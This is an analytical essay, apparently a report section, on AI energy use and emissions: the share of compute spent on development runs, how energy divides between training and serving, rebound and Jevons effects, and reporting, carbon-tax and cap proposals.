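A model's footprint also includes the experiments that led to it. The final training run of BLOOM caused 37% of the project's computing emissions, according to the model's own report, *BLOOM* (2022). Smaller trial models, evaluation and other processing caused the rest.

| Project | Share of the final run or runs | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 37% | Emissions |
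| OLMo models up to 13 billion parameters | 66% | Emissions |
| Olmo 3 | 18% | GPU-hours |
| Moshi | Under 4% | GPU-hours |
| OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai | Under 25% each | Spending on compute for research and development |

The OLMo figure comes from the 2025 study by Morrison and colleagues, who believed they were the first to publish the footprint of a language model's development. The 813 development runs they counted emitted 159 tonnes, and the final runs emitted 312 tonnes. They put development at about 50% of the final runs, or a third of the two combined, but their later paper on Olmo 3 describes it as about 50% of total compute. The rise to 82% for Olmo 3 is therefore steeper than the later paper suggests.

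Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations, is the most extreme case. Its developer, the French laboratory Kyutai, gave López-Rauhut and colleagues logs of 3,534 training runs. Designing and tuning the model took 71% of the compute. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%, and experiments for the published paper and safety tests took 11%. Developing the underlying text model, which followed a fairly standard design, took 6.5 times as much compute as its final training run, while developing the new speech model took about 40 times as much as its own final run.

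Making only Olmo 3's final runs more data-efficient would therefore save little, since halving their energy would cut the total for training and experiments by only about 10%. A better learning algorithm could save much more energy, because it would shorten the experiments too. But finding a good selection of data requires experiments as well. In the stage of Olmo 3 where the developers tested different mixtures of data, development used 97.5% of the compute.

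### Training and serving

After training, a model uses energy every time it answers a request, which developers call inference or serving. Luccioni and colleagues monitored a public copy of BLOOM for about 18 days. It handled 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 watt-hours per request. Around three-quarters of the energy was used to keep the model in memory, ready for requests.

At that rate, serving BLOOM would take 23 years to use the 433 MWh attributed to its final training run. It would match that run's emissions in less than three and a half years, because the copy ran in the United States on a much dirtier grid.

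Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word prompt, including a share of the energy for developing the model. At that rate, a service that answered a billion such prompts a day would use 600 megawatt-hours daily, and within three weeks it would pass the 12.3 gigawatt-hours that the whole Olmo 3 project used.

The emissions per request also depend on how requests arrive. Morrison and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B on a single H100 with a fixed set of 2,400 prompts. When all the prompts arrived at once, the GPU could process many together, and the model would need to answer 21 billion prompts to match the emissions from its training. When they arrived at one a second, the GPU was mostly idle, and the model would need to answer only about 1 billion.

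No single percentage can describe how energy divides between training and serving, though people often quote one. Kim and colleagues, in their review of carbon accounting, cite sources from 2024 and 2025 estimating that inference may take more than 90% of a language model's computing. But in *The future of AI workloads*, McKinsey expects inference to overtake training in AI data centres only by 2030. ABI Research puts the crossover in cloud capacity at 2033 in *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026).

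These figures can't all describe the same thing. Serving may well account for over 90% of a widely used model's lifetime energy use, even while its developer uses more than half of its chips to develop the next model. The two forecasts are of capacity, which differs from energy use because idle chips draw less power. The boundary between training and serving is also getting harder to draw, because generating rollouts is technically the same work as serving but counts as training. The older 90% figure shouldn't be used for AI as a whole, and companies haven't published the measurements that would replace it.

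### When more training data saves energy

If people use a model heavily, training on more data can reduce its lifetime energy use. Serving a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, the same as the forward pass in training. With N parameters, D training tokens and T tokens served,

lifetime compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

By the Chinchilla formula, a model half the size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.4 times as much text, which takes 21% more training compute. If the larger model has N parameters and trains on D tokens, the extra compute is 0.21 × 6 × N × D, or about 1.25 × N × D operations. The smaller model takes N operations per served token instead of 2N, so it saves N × T operations over T served tokens. It uses less compute in total once T exceeds about 1.25 × D.

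| Tokens served | Lifetime compute of the half-size model, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| None | +21% |
| 1.25 times the original training tokens | Equal |
| 10 times | −34% |
| 100 times | −48% |

In the worked example, the smaller model would have 300 million parameters, train on 29 billion tokens, and break even after serving 15 billion tokens. For a model like Chinchilla, with 1.4 trillion training tokens, the break-even point is about 1.75 trillion tokens served. A service that processes 100 billion tokens a day would reach that in under three weeks.

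The reverse trade, training a larger model on half the text, looks much worse. The larger model is more data-efficient, but it takes more compute to train and 2.4 times as much for every token served, so the gap grows with use. Better data or a better learning algorithm avoids this problem, since either can make a small model good enough with less training.

The break-even point is only approximate. With the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, the half-size model takes 26% more training compute, and the break-even point moves to about 1.55 times the original tokens. Two models with the same loss may also differ in usefulness. If the smaller one needs longer reasoning or more attempts to solve a problem, some of the saving disappears.

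Operation counts are also a rougher guide to energy use in serving than in training. In tests by Morrison and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B used 45% less energy than the 13-billion-parameter version when all the prompts arrived at once, close to what their sizes would suggest. At one request a second, it used only 7% less, because the GPU was idle most of the time with either model. Each request used so much more energy at that rate that the 7% saving was larger in kilowatt-hours than the 45% saving, so the break-even point needn't come later. But at that rate the smaller model would never cut lifetime energy by anything like half.

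The formula counts only the model's own arithmetic. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) describes how AI agents turn one request into many model calls, searches and checks, which also use ordinary processors, memory and networks. Using a smaller model doesn't reduce the energy used by this other hardware.

The break-even point for carbon depends on where each stage runs. If the developer trains on the 20-gram grid and serves at the world average of 458 grams, the smaller model has lower total emissions after serving 0.05 times the original training tokens. If the grids are swapped, it has to serve almost 29 times the original training tokens.

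The developer also needs 2.4 times as much text, and the calculation assumes that people use the smaller model no more than they would have used the larger one.

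## Whether savings per run lower the total

Step 5 of the argument, that savings on each run lower the total, holds only if developers don't respond to cheaper runs by doing more of them or making each one larger. Developers at the largest AI companies appear to have used most of their efficiency gains to build better models. Savings are more likely to last where people train models for a fixed purpose.

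### Rebound and backfire

The rebound effect is the share of an expected saving that increased use cancels:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a laboratory does 100 runs a year and a new method cuts the compute of each run by 30%, as ADEPT did for PPO. The laboratory expects to save as much compute as 30 old runs used.

| Runs after the change | Total compute, in old runs | Actual saving | Rebound |
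|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 0% |
| 120 | 84 | 16 | 47% |
| 143 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 160 | 112 | −12 | 140% |

A 30% saving per run disappears once a laboratory does about 43% more runs, because 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.43. Making each run 43% longer would have the same effect.

Economists call a rebound above 100% backfire, or the Jevons paradox. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient engines had increased the use of coal. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him as writing that people were confused to expect economical use of fuel to reduce consumption, and that "the very contrary is the truth". According to *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), some economists have considered backfire inevitable, while others doubt that it happens at all.

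Whether total use rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, ε. If the number of runs is proportional to price^(−ε), and the price of a run falls in line with its compute, then

total compute ∝ (compute per run)^(1 − ε)

Total compute falls if the elasticity ε is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. With the 30% saving, an elasticity of 0.5 lowers the total by 16%, and an elasticity of 1.5 raises it by 20%. But compute is rarely the only cost of a run. If staff and data make up half the cost, the 30% compute saving makes a run only 15% cheaper, and total compute falls as long as the elasticity is below about 2.2.

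*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for computation is elastic. It forecasts that even if hardware became another 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times, developers would put the gains into longer reasoning and larger deployments.

*Efficiency is Not Enough* (Wright, Igel and colleagues, 2023) describes a researcher who improves a model so that it trains on one GPU instead of two, in half the time. Each run now takes a quarter of the GPU-hours, so the researcher trains for longer, on more data, and tries a wider range of settings. The project ends up using more energy than it would have with the old model. By the formula, this happens once the project does more than four times as much training. The paper presents the example as plausible and doesn't measure how often it happens, but the logs of Moshi and Olmo 3 show how much of a project's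 compute can go into experiments.

A developer that saves money on data can also spend it on more computing. If it needs only half of a $500,000 set of expert answers and spends the $250,000 it saves on GPU time at the nanochat price, the extra computing uses about 103 MWh and emits 34 tonnes at the Texas carbon intensity. Economists call this an indirect rebound, because a saving on one product pays for more of another.

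### The prediction of a plateau

The best-known case for optimism came from Google. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) recommended four practices: more efficient models, chips designed for machine learning, efficient cloud data centres, and locations with clean electricity. They did not list training on fewer samples, but estimated that the four practices together could cut the energy used in training by up to 100 times and its emissions by up to 1,000 times.

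The main example is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. By 2021, a newer design called Primer, running on newer chips in a Google data centre, could match the original's quality with 83 times less energy and 747 times lower emissions.

Patterson and colleagues also corrected a well-known estimate by Strubell and colleagues that a neural architecture search had emitted 284 tonnes. The search had emitted 3.2 tonnes. Strubell and colleagues had no access to Google's records, so they assumed less efficient hardware and an average data centre, which made the estimate about 5 times too high. They also assumed that the search had trained full-size models, when it had used a much smaller test task, which inflated the estimate by a further factor of 18.7.

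Patterson and colleagues measured Google's energy use for one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021 to see whether efficiency was keeping up with growth. Machine learning accounted for 10% to 15% of that energy each time, although it was growing quickly. They predicted that if everybody adopted the four practices, the total footprint of training would stop growing and then shrink before the end of the decade.

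Google used 15.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy in 2020, and its total rose each year. Machine learning's share of that total stayed constant, so the energy it used rose too. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) reports that about two-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy went to training, which works out at 0.6 to 0.9 TWh in 2020. The measurements therefore showed that efficiency had slowed the growth of Google's machine-learning energy use, but not that the growth had stopped.

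The years since have not gone as predicted. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that Google's total emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite efficiency improvements and more purchases of renewable energy. That total covers much more than training, but individual training runs also used more energy. Patterson and colleagues put the energy used to train GPT-3 in 2020 at about 1.3 GWh, and an estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is 25 times higher.

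Patterson and colleagues did not account for how much developers would want to enlarge their models. Their prediction was conditional, and the decade isn't over, but the condition was the use of practices that Google was already following.

### Twelve years of training runs

The GPT-4 estimate comes from Morand and colleagues, who tested most directly whether efficiency has lowered the impact of training. Of the 897 notable machine-learning models in Epoch AI's database, 234 had enough information for them to estimate a footprint, and 132 of those process language or speech. Developers had reported the training time and number of chips for 131 models. For the other 103, they calculated the chip time from the number of FLOPs.

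Training GPT-4 took an estimated 57 million GPU-hours on A100 chips and used 32.8 GWh of energy, including cooling and other overheads. That is nearly three times the energy used by the whole Olmo 3 project. The estimated emissions are about 15,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a fifth of them from making the hardware.

Across the 234 models, energy use, carbon footprint and use of scarce metals rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025. Energy use per model grew at a fitted rate of 37% a year if the regression uses natural logarithms, or about 106% if it uses base 10. Release date explains only about a third of the variation because developers kept publishing small models alongside large ones.

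Morand and colleagues also recalculated the footprints as if electricity had become 25% cleaner every year from 2019, and emissions still rose. Cleaner electricity can't keep reducing emissions indefinitely, because the cleanest grids already emit only 15 to 20 grams per kilowatt-hour.

Individual estimates can be far off. For BLOOM, the method gives 220 tonnes, compared with published figures of 50 to 80, mainly because it assumes the wrong electricity supply. The database also over-represents models that advanced the state of the art, which tend to be large. These problems affect the exact rate of growth, but they are too small to have produced an exponential rise over twelve years.

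### Why growth alone doesn't prove a rebound

Morand and colleagues suggest that efficiency helped cause the growth. Models trained on more efficient chips used more energy in total, which fits what they call a producer rebound, in which developers use efficiency gains to build larger models.

Chips became more efficient and training runs became larger over the same years, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Investment and competition were also rising. Measuring a rebound requires knowing what developers would have done without the better chips.

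Suppose the compute per run grows 100-fold while chips become 10 times as efficient, so energy use per run grows tenfold. If developers would have done the same 100-fold computation on the old chips, the better chips saved 90% of the energy and there was no rebound. If developers would have kept their runs at the original size without the better chips, those chips raised energy use tenfold. The data would be the same in both cases, but the real effect is probably between the two, because runs of today's size would have been unaffordable on the chips of 2013.

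Their evidence on software is weaker. To track software efficiency, Morand and colleagues divide each model's training compute by its number of parameters, and expect the result to fall as designs improve. It stayed level or rose. By the rule of thumb for compute, however,

compute ÷ parameters ≈ 6 × tokens processed

so this measure mostly records how much text developers used. Chinchilla scores 4.7 times worse on it than Gopher, although it was the better model and took about the same compute to train.

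A fair measure of software efficiency holds performance fixed. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about a quarter of the compute of the nanochat run, newer datasets had made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and newer model designs and training methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, reaching the same performance took about 44 times less compute after six years, or a factor of 1.9 a year.

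Software efficiency therefore improved a great deal, mostly through better data, even though Morand and colleagues' measure showed no improvement. This strengthens their broader point. If the small-scale result carries over to large models, then each year the compute needed for a given performance roughly halved, while the compute used for pre-training grew about fourfold.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, find the same pattern in hardware. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although each generation does more computation per watt than the last. As with the training runs, these figures don't show how many GPUs Nvidia would have shipped without these efficiency gains.

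Luccioni and colleagues accept the criticism that the Jevons paradox oversimplifies the links between efficiency, growth and behaviour, and they recall that alarming forecasts of computers' electricity use in the early 2000s were wrong. Efficiency did hold back consumption for a while. Patterson and colleagues cite a finding that data centres' computing capacity grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018 while their energy use grew by only 6%. Morand and colleagues note that this no longer holds.

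### When text is the bottleneck

Data efficiency can also increase compute for reasons unrelated to price. A laboratory with plenty of chips but too little text can't make good use of a larger model unless each token becomes more useful.

Model size and text should grow in equal proportion, so a method that makes each token worth k tokens lets a laboratory with a fixed amount of text justify a model k times as large. If the method also requires processing k times as many tokens, for example by repeating the text, compute grows by a factor of k².

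The table compares each of four cases with a single pass over the same text by a model sized to suit that text. The figures for real epochs use Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for the value of repeated text.

| How each token becomes more useful | Worth of each token | Model size | Tokens processed | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithm, one pass | 10 times | 10 times | the same | 10 times |
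| Ten epochs, if repeats were as good as new text | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| Four real epochs | 3.7 times | 3.7 times | 4 times | 15 times |
| Sixteen real epochs | 10.5 times | 10.5 times | 16 times | 168 times |

Compute therefore does not always rise with the square of k. A better algorithm that needs only one pass raises compute by a factor of k, while actually repeating the data raises it by somewhat more than k², because repeated data becomes less useful. Muennighoff and colleagues would choose a smaller model than the one used in the table, which would lower the totals a little.

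The better algorithm in the top row would instead reduce compute for a developer with plenty of text and a fixed target loss. That developer could reach the target with the same model and a tenth of the tokens, cutting compute by 90%. The algorithm can therefore raise or cut compute tenfold, depending on what the developer is short of.

The largest AI laboratories are running short of text. At the growth rates that Kim and colleagues cite, the laboratories will want 32 times as much text in five years, but the web will have only 16% more. To make up the difference, they would have to get about 28 times as much out of each token as they do now.

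Total energy use would rise by less than these figures suggest. A laboratory that has already bought its chips won't leave them idle if it runs short of training text, because it can use them for reinforcement learning, generating synthetic text or serving customers. In the short run, data efficiency mostly changes what the chips are used for. In the longer run, it makes buying more chips worthwhile, which could raise total energy use.

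### Where savings should last

Savings per run are most likely to lower the total when the task is fixed. A company that retrains its spam filter every month doesn't need a better filter each time training becomes cheaper. A teacher who switches a class from DQN to PPO lowers the class's electricity use, because the exercise stays the same.

*Counting Carbon* (2023) examined 95 models spanning nine years and found no consistent rise in training emissions within individual tasks. For machine translation, emissions peaked in 2019 and then fell. The sample was small, not fully representative, and mostly predates the boom in chatbots. Still, the result suggests that much of the growth in emissions since then has come from developers taking on more ambitious tasks rather than doing old ones less efficiently.

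A fixed budget stops the total from rising but doesn't necessarily lower it. If a university group gets 10,000 GPU-hours a year and uses all of them, a method that halves the compute per run gives it twice as many runs and saves no electricity, a rebound of 100%. Patterson and colleagues suggest that budgets may help explain why machine learning's share of Google's energy use held steady. For efficiency to lower the total, whoever sets the budget has to cut it.

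Shared datasets and designs can save energy for many users. The architecture search whose energy use Strubell and colleagues overestimated used 7.5 MWh, and Google saved 15 times that much by training one large model, Meena, with the resulting design. Wilson and colleagues' pruned ImageNet would work similarly, because most researchers use ImageNet to meet reviewers' expectations, however much a run costs. Even so, with savings of 24% to 33% per run, 32% to 49% more runs would cancel the benefit.

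### Better models or smaller runs

Two companies recently published data that help show how they use their efficiency gains. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the losses of OpenAI's base models, which have finished pre-training but not reinforcement learning, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, GPT-4's was about 0.91, and newer models have gone below 0.8.

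In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time.

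OpenAI's models improved faster than before. If OpenAI had instead used its efficiency gains to make runs smaller, the loss would have stayed level while energy use fell. The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for the improvement. When model and text grow in the proportion that requires the least compute, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to compute^(−0.15). Lowering the loss from 0.80 to 0.64, about a year's progress at the new rate, would take at least four times as much compute, or an equal gain in efficiency. That minimum assumes E is zero. If E were 0.4, it would take about 30 times as much.

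Efficiency gains of 1.9-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's small experiments, would cover only part of this, but OpenAI's gains may well be larger. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI applied two years of research at once in a model from around March 2026, then scaled up several times using compute it already had. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commenter who thinks compute efficiency accounts for a large part of recent progress.

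Under either explanation, OpenAI used the gains to get better models. The record doesn't include compute or electricity, so it can't show whether the company used more energy, or how much more. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which can improve a model a great deal without changing its pre-training loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability.

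Figures for the whole sector suggest that electricity use will grow, although they don't separate training from other uses. Schön and colleagues cite McKinsey estimates that global demand for data-centre capacity was about 60 gigawatts in 2023 and will reach 171 to 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI accounting for around 70% of it by then. Data centres drawing 60 gigawatts at full load would use as much energy in 33 minutes as Morand and colleagues estimate for training GPT-4. A developer could therefore make the training run for its next flagship model much more efficient without visibly changing the sector's total.

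Serving models to users also makes these totals harder to interpret. According to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), Google reported cutting the energy for a typical Gemini text prompt by a factor of 33 in one year, but expected rising energy demand to make its emissions harder to reduce. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) argues that even if developers do fewer large training runs, cheaper models will spread into search engines, office software and phones, so a smaller training footprint doesn't show that the total footprint is smaller.

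### Reporting, prices and limits

Better reporting would allow a proper test of step 5. Morand and colleagues propose that every paper on a new model state the training time, the type and number of chips, the server configuration, how heavily the hardware was used, and the type, efficiency and location of the data centre. For claims about data efficiency, developers would also need to report the number of distinct samples, the number processed, and the compute used in experiments. These figures would show a rebound if total compute fell by less than compute per run.

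Most such reporting is voluntary. At the 2025 Paris summit on AI, several countries and 37 companies formed a coalition to develop standards for measuring energy use. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* criticises governments and companies for going no further than voluntary commitments. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of many general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy consumption, but only for regulators. Schön and colleagues want mandatory assessments before a model's release, with independent checks and public results.

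Prices can change the incentive to use more compute, while reporting doesn't. If a method cuts the compute of each run by 30%, a tax that makes compute 43% more expensive keeps the cost of a run the same, so there is no direct rebound. A carbon tax would have to be very high to do this. The nanochat run cost $73 and emitted about 10 kilograms of CO2, so raising its price by 43% would take a tax of about $3,100 per tonne. A tax of $100 per tonne would add a dollar. That tax would do more to encourage developers to move training to cleaner grids, where they could avoid most of it, than to limit how much compute they use.

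A cap on energy or emissions fixes the total in advance. If developers reach the cap, data efficiency doesn't lower emissions, but it lets them train better models within the limit, which could make a strict cap easier to accept. Luccioni and colleagues observe that proposals to limit the scale of AI or tax data centres' carbon remain on the fringes of the field.

AI companies are now discussing a limit on pre-training loss for safety reasons. Pachocki proposes that each company agree not to go below a given loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. As a side effect, once a developer reached the permitted loss, better data or algorithms could only lower the cost and energy use of pre-training, so step 5 would hold for that stage.

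Developers would probably use the saved compute elsewhere. Lorica, summarising Kaplan's objections, notes that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among openly available reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If that carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Developers would pursue the remaining progress largely through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, both of which use a lot of energy.
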